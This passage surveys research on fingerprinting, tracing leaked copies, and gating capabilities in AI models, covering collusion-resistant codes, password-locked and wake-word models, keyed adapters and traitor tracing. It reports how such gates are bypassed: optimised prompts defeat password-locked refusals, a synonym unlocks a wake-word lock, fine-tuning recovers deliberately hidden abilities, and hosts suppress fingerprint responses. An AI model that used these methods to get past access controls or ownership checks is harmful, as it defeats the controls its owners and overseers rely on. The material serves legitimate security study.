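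A copy's codeword is thus a string of M bits, with a 1 for each pair the copy contains. The scheme relies on its own form of the marking assumption, which Nasery and colleagues call unanimous response. Under this assumption, a coalition whose copies all produce the same output has to return that output.

They tested the scheme with 2,048 copies, three colluders and p = 0.243. The coalition could follow the majority of its copies, follow the minority, refuse to answer whenever the copies disagreed, or use the most damaging strategy from their proof. Tracing was nearly perfect once there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 in each copy.

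This number is enough to distinguish three colluders from outsiders. All three colluders have a given pair with probability $0.243^3$, or 1.4 percent, so they share about 29 of the 2,048 pairs. If they refuse to answer whenever they disagree, the owner sees only those 29 responses, and each colluder scores 29. An outsider has about 7 of these pairs on average, and the highest-scoring of the 2,045 outsiders probably has about 15.

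This kind of trace exposes all 2,048 queries. If the owner then treats them as public, it needs a new set for the next trace. A copy with room for 24,576 pairs could hold its share of about 49 sets.

### How the number of pairs grows with the coalition

For K colluders, Nasery and colleagues prove that the owner can identify at least one of them, except with probability δ, if the number of pairs is of order

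$$M = O\!\left(2^K K^{K+1} \log\frac{N}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof sets p = 1/(2K). It first shows that about $2K\ln(2N/\delta)$ responses shared by the whole coalition are enough to lift some member's score above every outsider's, even if the coalition adds misleading responses of its own. But all K members have a given pair only with probability $p^K = (2K)^{-K}$. Allowing a factor of two for bad luck, the owner needs

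$$M = 2 \cdot 2K\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\cdot(2K)^K = 4 \cdot 2^K K^{K+1}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

The next table applies this formula to 2,048 copies and a 1 percent chance of failure.

| Colluders K | $2^K K^{K+1}$ | $K^2$ | Pairs required by the proof | Pairs in each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 1,700 | 410 |
| 3 | 648 | 9 | 33,500 | 5,600 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 25 | 26 million | 2.6 million |

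As the number of colluders rises from two to five, the factor in the bound grows more than 15,000-fold, while $K^2$, which governs the length of Tardos's code, grows about sixfold. Llama-3.1-8B could hold the pairs needed for the guarantee against three colluders. For five, each copy would need about a hundred times as many pairs as Nasery and colleagues managed to train into that model.

The figure of 26 million pairs for five colluders is an upper bound for one simple rule, so tracing them may take fewer. For three colluders, the bound is about sixteen times the number of pairs needed in the test.

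Still, some exponential growth is unavoidable in this scheme because every pair has the same bias p, which a coalition can treat as known. Huang and Moulin's capacity for known biases more than halves with each extra colluder, so the required length more than doubles. Tardos's code avoids this by using varied, secret biases. With a single p of 1/20, the proof's value for ten colluders, all ten have the same pair only about once in ten trillion pairs.

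As with Tardos's code, the number of copies matters much less. The owner can also issue copies one at a time, because the draws for a new copy don't depend on those for earlier copies.

### A host that withholds the response

A host controls what its service returns, so it doesn't have to respect unanimous response. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published fingerprinting schemes against one malicious host. Anshul Nasery, Pramod Viswanath and Sewoong Oh worked on both papers, and the ten schemes included their own query-response pairs.

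The host in this test has a single marked copy, knows how the scheme works and can change the weights. It doesn't know the owner's random choices and has no other model of the same quality to answer in the copy's place. The researchers measured the share of fingerprint queries that failed to verify and used four benchmarks to check that the model remained useful to customers. Every query failed for eight schemes, including the query-response pairs, while 94 and 65 percent failed for the other two.

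Under the marking assumption, a host with only one copy must return every trained response, because it has no other copy to compare. These hosts suppressed responses that their only copy would have given. The bound for K colluders therefore doesn't protect against them. Neither does sharing pairs among copies, which limits only what hosts can learn by comparing copies.

A suppressed response counts as an erased symbol in a fingerprinting code. The robust code that Cohen and colleagues use would have to be about three times as long to tolerate losing 65 percent of the responses, and about 17 times as long for 94 percent. If all the responses are lost, no length is enough. The result is a missed trace rather than a false accusation, because a missing response can't implicate an innocent licensee.

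In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues designed a marker for cases where the thief controls how the model runs and what it returns. A trusted authority generates a secret key and uses it to build an encoder, a small fixed network that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a text that the authority has kept secret, sends the scrambled version to the suspected service, and compares the reply with the original.

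The encoder stays outside the model, so a thief can't find it in the weights. The model also writes its reply in an error-correcting code, so the judge can recover the text after some changes, and the judge accepts a close match. Xiong and colleagues report that verification succeeded every time on 12 models, against more than ten attacks that included fine-tuning, deleted words and paraphrased replies. The success rates of the earlier methods they tested fell to zero under some of these attacks.

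The ten-scheme test did not include iSeal, so the two results don't contradict each other. But error correction can repair a reply only if the host sends one. Hosts can filter out unnatural queries, which is why Nasery and colleagues chose natural sentences, but iSeal's queries are scrambled text. iSeal also lowered Mistral 7B's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from 64 to 55 percent, although three other models lost only one to three points.

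Xiong and colleagues use "collusion" to describe a thief who sees a query and its response in one lawsuit and passes them to someone else, who then trains another stolen copy to forget them. This differs from collusion by comparing marked copies. The iSeal marker withstood the attack in their tests because the model had learned a general rule for unscrambling text, and forgetting one example did not remove that rule. The marker proves who owns the model but doesn't identify the licensee who leaked it.

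### Training copies to survive averaging

Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to stay small because a coalition of K hosts that runs every question through all K copies pays K times as much for each answer. Attackers can avoid this cost by averaging the copies' weights, much as they can average sound recordings, because the merged model is no larger than a single copy.

*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured what averaging does to trained responses. It studied federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their data. Each party trains its own copy, and a coordinator combines the changes and sends back updated copies, each of which it can give a different marker. When two parties averaged copies of an image classifier that had ordinary markers, the merged classifier still did its main task well but gave far fewer of the trained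 responses.

In BlackCATT, every party's copy learns labels for the same 250 secret images, but each copy has its own list of labels. The labels are the symbols of a Tardos-style code, which has 10 or 100 symbols depending on the classifier's number of classes. A merged classifier violates the marking assumption when it gives an image a label that none of the colluders' copies learned. This happens often with ordinary training, because averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't change their output in a simple way.

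The coordinator therefore rehearses the attack during training. While marking copy j, it averages that copy with each of five others and adds a penalty if the merged classifier gives the wrong labels:

$$L_j = \sum_{m} \min\bigl(\mathrm{CE}_j(\theta_{jm}),\ \mathrm{CE}_m(\theta_{jm})\bigr), \qquad \theta_{jm} = \tfrac12(\theta_j + \theta_m).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the weights of copy j, and $\mathrm{CE}_j$ is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a classifier's output fits the labels assigned to copy j. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two penalties, training penalises the merged classifier only for departing from both copies' labels, which pushes it toward obeying the marking assumption. The coordinator also adjusts the secret images so that slight differences between copies are enough to change the label.

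Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested this with 20 parties and 100 random coalitions of each size. At the end of training, the coordinator traced every coalition of two. It also traced every coalition of five when the classifier had 100 labels, but missed 54 percent of them when it had ten. Having more labels probably helped, although the two classifiers also had different architectures. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues consider an even chance of being caught a sufficient deterrent, though a model may leak only once.

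Leaks from earlier in the training were harder to trace. After 250 of the 1,500 rounds, the ten-label classifier was already 86.5 percent accurate, compared with 87.6 percent at the end. If two parties merged copies from that round, the coordinator missed them 63 percent of the time with the secret images it was using then, and every time with the final images. A coordinator therefore has to keep its old images to have any chance of tracing such leaks.

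The usual bound on false accusations isn't strictly valid for BlackCATT, because it assumes that the secret images are independent of the labels, and the coordinator adjusts the images to fit the labels. With the allowed error rate set at one in a million, the researchers saw no false accusations. They then raised the rate to 10 percent so that errors would be common enough to count. The coordinator accused an innocent party in at most 4.2 percent of traces and accused someone in 8.4 percent of tests on unrelated classifiers that nobody had stolen.

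These results depend on a coordinator that all parties can trust, and they cover only image classifiers and at most 60 parties. A text-generating model doesn't output labels from a fixed list, so BlackCATT would need an extra component to turn the model's text into symbols.

### Codewords in a mixture-of-experts model

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) puts Tardos-style codewords into language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The paper's system, PPMoE, hides symbols in these choices. When a prompt begins with a secret trigger, the marked copy sends the prompt's last token to an expert that stands for a particular symbol.

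A standard PPMoE codeword has 16 positions, each with its own trigger and four possible symbols. The owner trains one small change to the weights for every combination of position and symbol, 64 in all. To produce a licensee's copy, the owner adds the 16 changes that encode the licensee's codeword. The training took 1.3 hours for one model and 2.1 hours for another on a single graphics processor. After that, a desktop computer could assemble each new copy in a few seconds.

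An owner who obtains a leaked file can subtract the original weights from it and calculate how much of each of the 64 changes the remainder contains. For an unaltered copy, the result is almost exactly 1 for the 16 changes in the codeword and almost exactly 0 for the rest. Liu and colleagues identified every copy correctly with up to 10,000 licensees. They recovered the whole codeword in 234 of 240 trials when they could see only a model's text output. The marked models kept 96.9 percent of the original models' accuracy on average, but one of them, Moonlight, fell from 55.8 to 49.9 percent on a programming test.

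#### What an average reveals

Suppose five licensees average their copies, and at one position their symbols are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3. The owner finds 40 percent of the change for symbol 0, 20 percent of the change for symbol 1 and 40 percent of the change for symbol 3, and can therefore count how many members have each symbol. Under an interleaving attack, the owner would see only one member's symbol at that position, so averaging reveals much more about the coalition.

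Liu and colleagues tested coalitions of 2 to 100 members. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the size of the largest coalition for which the owner identified every member in every trial. The second is the size of the largest coalition for which the owner identified at least one member in every trial.

| Symbols | Positions | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
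| 4 | 8 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

With 10,000 licensees, the standard code traced up to five colluders, and the longest code with 16 symbols traced up to 20. The highest figure, a coalition of 100, is weak evidence of tracing ability because that test had only 100 licensees, so all of them were guilty and any name would have been correct. The results were identical for all five models in the study, so the limits appear to come from the codewords rather than from how well each model retains them.

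In an appendix, Liu and colleagues work out a limit by counting. If c members average their copies and there are q symbols, the number of possible counts at one position is $\binom{c+q-1}{q-1}$. Two coalitions with the same counts at all k positions produce identical weights, and then no owner can name all the members without risking a false accusation. To give every coalition of c among n licensees its own pattern, the code must satisfy

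$$\binom{n}{c} \le \binom{c+q-1}{q-1}^{k}.$$

This condition is necessary but not sufficient for naming every member. With 10,000 licensees and the standard code, it holds for coalitions of up to 14, but in the tests the owner failed to name anyone in at least one trial with eight, the next size tested after five. The appendix also lacks a bound on false accusations like the one Tardos proved. In the tests, the owner named nobody when the evidence was ambiguous.

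PPMoE draws its symbols following Tardos's theory, but its codewords are far too short for the theory's guarantee. For five interleaving attackers among 10,000 licensees and an error rate of 0.001, the best possible four-symbol code needs roughly 270 positions, but the standard PPMoE codeword has 16. The good results therefore rely on the extra information in an average. Liu and colleagues tested only averages in which every copy counts equally, and only with an owner who could inspect the merged file. Their results don't show whether an owner who can only query a merged model could trace it.

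### Making merged copies useless

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, try to prevent a coalition from producing a working merged model. They work with diffusion models that generate images from text descriptions. Each licensee's copy hides a 48-bit identifier in every image it produces. Fei and colleagues decided against a tracing code partly because 48 bits may be too few for one, and partly because a code can help only after a coalition has merged its copies.

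Before delivering a copy, the owner rearranges and rescales some of its internal weights and reverses the signs of others, using a pattern specific to that licensee. The changes cancel out within the copy, so it produces the same images as the original. They don't cancel if two copies are averaged, because weights at the same position in the two files have different functions.

The researchers measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The distance rose from 23 to 79 when two licensees averaged their copies of Stable Diffusion 2. A coalition that keeps its copies separate also gains little, since each image still contains the complete identifier of the copy that made it.

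The protection lasts only until colluders can realign their copies, and the owner then has no way to trace them. It is also unsuitable for federated learning. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues point out that the parties there must constantly combine updates from different copies, and a transformation that ruins merged models would ruin those updates too.

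## Markers that switch behaviour on or off

Gating is harder than tracing because a gate has to decide on each request as it arrives. If it accepts a forged or leaked marker, the attacker gets the gated capability immediately, and identifying the attacker later doesn't undo what the agent did.

Gating is also easier to defeat than tracing. Attackers who want to escape tracing must damage a marker, which is why coalitions compare copies. Passing a gate takes only a working marker, which any authorised user can give them. Making a password longer does not prevent this, because a copy works as well as the original.

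Tolerance for errors helps in tracing but weakens a gate. A tracing marker should survive damage, so its reader accepts imperfect matches. A gate that does the same also accepts some guesses.

Published gates for neural networks differ in where they keep the secret and in how many people share it.

| Design | Where the secret sits | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Password | In the prompt | All authorised users |
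| Wake words | In the prompt, as a greeting that contains the model's name | All authorised users |
| Keyed routing | In a special first token of the prompt | Everyone in an organisation |
| Key-conditioned transform | In a key sent with the request, plus a secret on the server | Everyone with the same role |
| Feature lock | Nowhere, because the provider checks the account | Nobody |
| Split weight factors | In an encrypted file that each user opens with a personal key | All users, since every file contains the same factors |
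| Weight arrangement | In a list of weights to swap, kept apart from the model | Everyone at the same level of access |

### Passwords and wake words

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether evaluators could uncover an ability that a model hides. For programming tasks, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

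On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one ability also restored others, including some behind different passwords, so separate passwords don't isolate capabilities from each other once an attacker can fine-tune the model.

A customer who can only send prompts is in a weaker position. *SudoLM* (2024) locks selected knowledge behind a key of ten random tokens, which authorised users put in the system prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible keys, so nobody will guess the right one. But attackers may be able to get past the lock without the key. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) trained password-locked models to refuse when the password was missing, then attacked them with automatically optimised prompts. In the worst case,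 97 percent of the attacks got a response with no sign of refusal.

Wake words are passwords that people can remember. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for organisations that fine-tune a model through a vendor's service and fear that their access key will leak. In the training data, 90 percent of prompts begin with a phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" and are paired with normal answers. The other 10 percent lack the phrase and are paired with refusals.

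Without the phrase, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini answered 1 percent of multiple-choice questions but 19 percent of medical dialogue questions. Su and colleagues also tried other words on two locked versions of a model:

| Word tried | Questions answered, locked with "Vivid" | Questions answered, locked with "SylphicMind" |
|---|---|---|
| Three words of similar meaning | 99.8%, 99.8% and 100% | 99.8%, 0.2% and 0.2% |
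| "Spark" | 33% | 0% |
| "Echo" | 17% | 0% |
| Random characters | 4% | 0% |

The paper concludes that invented names are safer than dictionary words, and the table supports that, but one of the three substitutes for the invented name, "EtherealMind", worked almost every time. An ordinary password check accepts only an exact match, whereas a network that has learned to respond to a phrase may also respond to similar phrases, and its owner can't list them all in advance.

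### Gates on the operator's servers

An operator that hosts the model can keep the gate out of users' reach. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, use this setup to protect private data. They train two adapters (small sets of weights added to a fixed model), one on the original records and the other on records with personal details masked. A small router picks the adapter for each request.

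The router uses only the model's internal state at the first token, where the organisation's key belongs. Because the model processes tokens from left to right, nothing later in the prompt can affect that state. A user without the key therefore can't write a prompt that makes the router select the other adapter.

A stolen key works until the organisation revokes it. To revoke it, the organisation replaces the numbers that represent the key inside the model and retrains the router, leaving the model and both adapters unchanged. Everyone who used the old key then needs the new one. Because they all had the same key, a stolen key can't be traced to whoever leaked it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave misuse by authorised insiders out of scope because they see no way to distinguish it from legitimate use.

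*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles the model's internal state just before the output layer unless the request comes with the right key. Separate keys unlock the general, coding and mathematical roles. The right key unlocked its role for 91 to 96 percent of prompts, and a wrong key unlocked it for at most 10 percent. The tests were very small, with 20 items per benchmark.

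In normal use, Khan's software returns a block message without running the model when the key is missing, so the gate works much like an ordinary login. The gate fails if someone removes the scrambling step. Khan also doesn't claim to protect against a user with a valid key who trains another model on the answers.

He and colleagues control access to features without a secret. When a customer logs in, the provider attaches an adapter for each feature the customer hasn't paid for, such as mathematics or database queries, and the adapter makes the model refuse requests for that feature. To make the refusals hard to break, the researchers searched during training for the changes to the model's internal state most likely to produce an answer, and trained the adapter to refuse despite those changes.

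The kinds of attack that succeeded up to 97 percent of the time against passwords succeeded at most 5 percent of the time here. The measure counts any response without words such as "sorry" or "unable" as a success, so it may include useless answers. He and colleagues say the design prevents credential sharing because customers have no password for the model. But a customer who shares an account login still shares the features it unlocks. The results cover only customers who send prompts, not anyone who can fine-tune the weights.

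### Gates in a file that the user holds

A model on the user's own device has no server to check requests. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*, therefore make the delivered file incomplete. They shrink the output of certain layers by a factor α, which a later step must undo by multiplying by 1/α. They split that correction into two numbers:

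$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = r_{\text{emb}} \times r_{\text{key}}.$$

If α is 0.25, the correction is 4, which could be 0.2 × 20. The file contains the 0.2, and the 20 comes in a separate encrypted credential that each user opens with a personal key. On six image classifiers, authorised users got almost exactly the original accuracy, but average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds. When the researchers bypassed the login check, the model didn't work properly because it lacked the second set of numbers.

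Each user has a personal key, but every credential contains the same numbers, so a user who extracts them can pass them on without leaving any trace of whose credential they came from. Song and colleagues assume that authorised users don't share. Cancelling one user's credential after a leak wouldn't help, because the numbers would keep working until the owner changed them and replaced every user's model.

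*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its key is a short list of sensitive weights and their correct values, which the locked file lacks. Once a user writes those values back into the file, it becomes an ordinary working model that anyone can copy.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish a model whose restricted abilities only authorised users can reach. These users have a key that rearranges about 5 percent of the weights by swapping parts between layers. Developers train the model from the start to work in both arrangements, then teach the restricted material only to the rearranged version. For a model with 180 million weights, the key is about 6 kilobytes.

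In the main test, the rearranged model memorised 400 invented biographies, and the public version could recall none of them. El Feghali and colleagues then tried to extract them:

- They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes through the data.
- They applied random parts of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90 percent of it.
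- They looked for the movable weights by size. This identified them only roughly, with an F1 score of 54 percent, and did not reveal how to rearrange them.

El Feghali and colleagues contrast the fine-tuning result with the ease of unlocking password-locked models. The comparison isn't quite fair to passwords, because one invented biography gives no clue to the next, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues tested skills such as programming, where one example helps with many problems. The fine-tuning test also didn't include a password-locked model trained on the same biographies.

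The largest model tested had 650 million weights, and the paper offers no cryptographic proof. The partial-key result doesn't help against an authorised user, who has the whole key. If one such user publishes the key, it will unlock every copy already downloaded, and the developer can't recall those copies.

### Personal keys that identify a traitor

In pay television, a company sends the same encrypted film to all its subscribers, and some of them, called traitors, may combine their personal keys in a pirate decoder. In 1994, Chor, Fiat and Naor introduced traitor tracing, a provable way to identify at least one traitor from such a decoder. *Tracing traitors*, the journal version they wrote with Pinkas, presents it as a way to find the source of a leak whenever many parties hold keys to sensitive data.

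In a simple version, the company makes several rows of keys and gives each subscriber one key from every row. It splits the film's key into as many pieces as there are rows, so that a decoder needs all the pieces, and encrypts each piece under every key in its row. With four rows of three keys, two traitors might build this decoder:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber A | Key 1 | Key 3 | Key 2 | Key 2 |
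| Subscriber B | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 1 | Key 3 |
| Pirate decoder | Key 1 | Key 3 | Key 1 | Key 2 |

The decoder needs a key from each row, and A and B can supply only keys they have. In row 2 they have no choice. Each subscriber's set of keys is thus a codeword, and the encryption enforces the marking assumption, which film and sound systems cannot guarantee. The company can open the decoder, read its keys and trace them with a fingerprinting code. However, each broadcast must carry twelve encrypted pieces instead of one encrypted key.

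#### Tracing a decoder without opening it

A pirate may seal the decoder or disguise its keys. In black-box tracing, the company only feeds the decoder test broadcasts and checks whether it decrypts them.

Suppose each of N users has a single key, and every broadcast contains N encrypted copies of the film's key, one per user. The tracer replaces the first copy with random data, then the first two, and so on, measuring how often the decoder still works at each stage. The decoder works at the start and must fail once all N copies are random. If its success rate drops when the tracer replaces copy 37, the decoder contains user 37's key, because nobody without that key can tell the real copy 37 from random data. The basic code of Boneh and Shaw uses the same reasoning.

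With c traitors, noticeable drops can occur in at most c places. If the decoder worked every time at the start, the drops add up to 1, so at least one of them is about 1/c or more. The method therefore works for coalitions of any size, although small drops take more tests to detect.

#### What it costs

For a million users, that scheme adds a million encrypted keys to every broadcast. Boneh, Sahai and Waters constructed a system that also resists coalitions of any size, but its ciphertext size grows as $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 units for a million users. The size of each user's private key does not depend on N.

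Other schemes keep the broadcast short but make the users' keys longer. Each user holds one key for every position of a fingerprinting code, and each broadcast uses a single position chosen at random. With ten traitors among a million users, even the best possible code would need at least 4,100 keys per user. A decoder that ignores some positions still works most of the time, so the company may need a robust code.

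#### Revocation

Once the company has identified a traitor, it can stop encrypting for the traitor's key. If it encrypts a separate copy for each of N users, it leaves out the traitor's copy. More compact schemes need an extra mechanism to exclude one user without replacing everyone else's keys. Either way, the pirate decoder stops working on new films once the company has excluded every key in it, because the decoder has to decrypt a new ciphertext for each film.

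Revocation can't take back films that the decoder has already decrypted. Traitors can also avoid tracing by sharing the decrypted film instead of their keys.

### Marking a program instead of a key

*Collusion Resistant Watermarking Schemes for Cryptographic Functionalities* (Yang, Au and colleagues, 2017) extended protection against collusion to programs. The issuer gives each recipient a program that does the same job but contains a different hidden message. Attackers who pool their copies should be unable to remove the message without substantially changing what the program does. Yang and colleagues found that existing schemes either couldn't carry different messages or failed when attackers colluded.

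Researchers built a secure watermarking scheme for pseudorandom functions and used it to mark several other cryptographic functions. A pseudorandom function uses a key, and its outputs look random to anyone without that key. This suits watermarking because an issuer can change the outputs at a few secret inputs, and the new values look as random as the old ones. Attackers with two copies would have to find one of those inputs to see a difference, and there are far too many possible inputs to search.

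This doesn't work for every program. If attackers can learn a function from its answers, they can write a new, unmarked program that computes it. Language models can be learned this way, at least approximately. The watermarking proof protects a program whose function stays nearly the same, but the laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation only needed a model that was useful enough.

### What the proofs protect

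Traitor tracing protects decryption. The ciphertext is useless without a valid key, so any working decoder must contain one. Yang and colleagues protect a keyed function, whose outputs nobody can predict without the key or a marked program. Both proofs assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attackers to solve.

Training a neural network to respond to a phrase does not ensure that only people who know the phrase can unlock the ability behind it, because the ability is in the weights whether or not anyone types the phrase. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered such an ability with a handful of examples, and Su and colleagues unlocked one with a synonym, without having to break any encryption.

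A vendor could use traitor tracing to distribute an encrypted model file. The proof would apply if a licensee leaked the decryption key, but not if they leaked the decrypted file, which would be identical for everyone unless the vendor had also marked the weights. Likewise, a customer who gets past a gate on a server can forward the model's answers without revealing a key.

### No gate yet has a coalition bound

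No published gate for a neural network appears to combine personal markers with a proven bound on coalitions. Song and colleagues use personal keys but assume that no one shares them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) comes closer, connecting an image classifier to a separate circuit that checks digital signatures. Without a valid personal key, the combined system is no more accurate than guessing.

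The same keys can trace a leaked copy. Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 users and assigned each one a different set of labels for 100 test images. Each user's copy matched its own labels perfectly and never matched more than 23 percent of another user's. Their proofs assume that signatures are hard to forge and that attackers can query the system but not inspect it. Someone who has the file could separate the classifier, which is an ordinary network, from the circuit. Ngo and colleagues don't analyse users who pool their copies or keys.

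Researchers have measured resistance to coalitions in federated learning, but for tracing rather than gating. *ZK-Trace* (2026) combines cryptographic credentials for participants with marked copies of a shared model that detects interference with satellite navigation. It traced all ten coalitions of two and all ten of three. With five colluders, it traced 70 percent of coalitions on navigation data and 20 percent on a standard image set, without accusing an innocent participant. The attackers in these tests did not try to frame a particular innocent person. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues found that their classifier marks mostly survived when colluders combined randomly chosen layers from their copies instead of averaging the copies. In both schemes, the marker identifies a leaked copy but doesn't stop anyone from using it.

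The image generators that stop working when licensees average their copies block only merging, so an unmerged copy still works for anyone who receives it.
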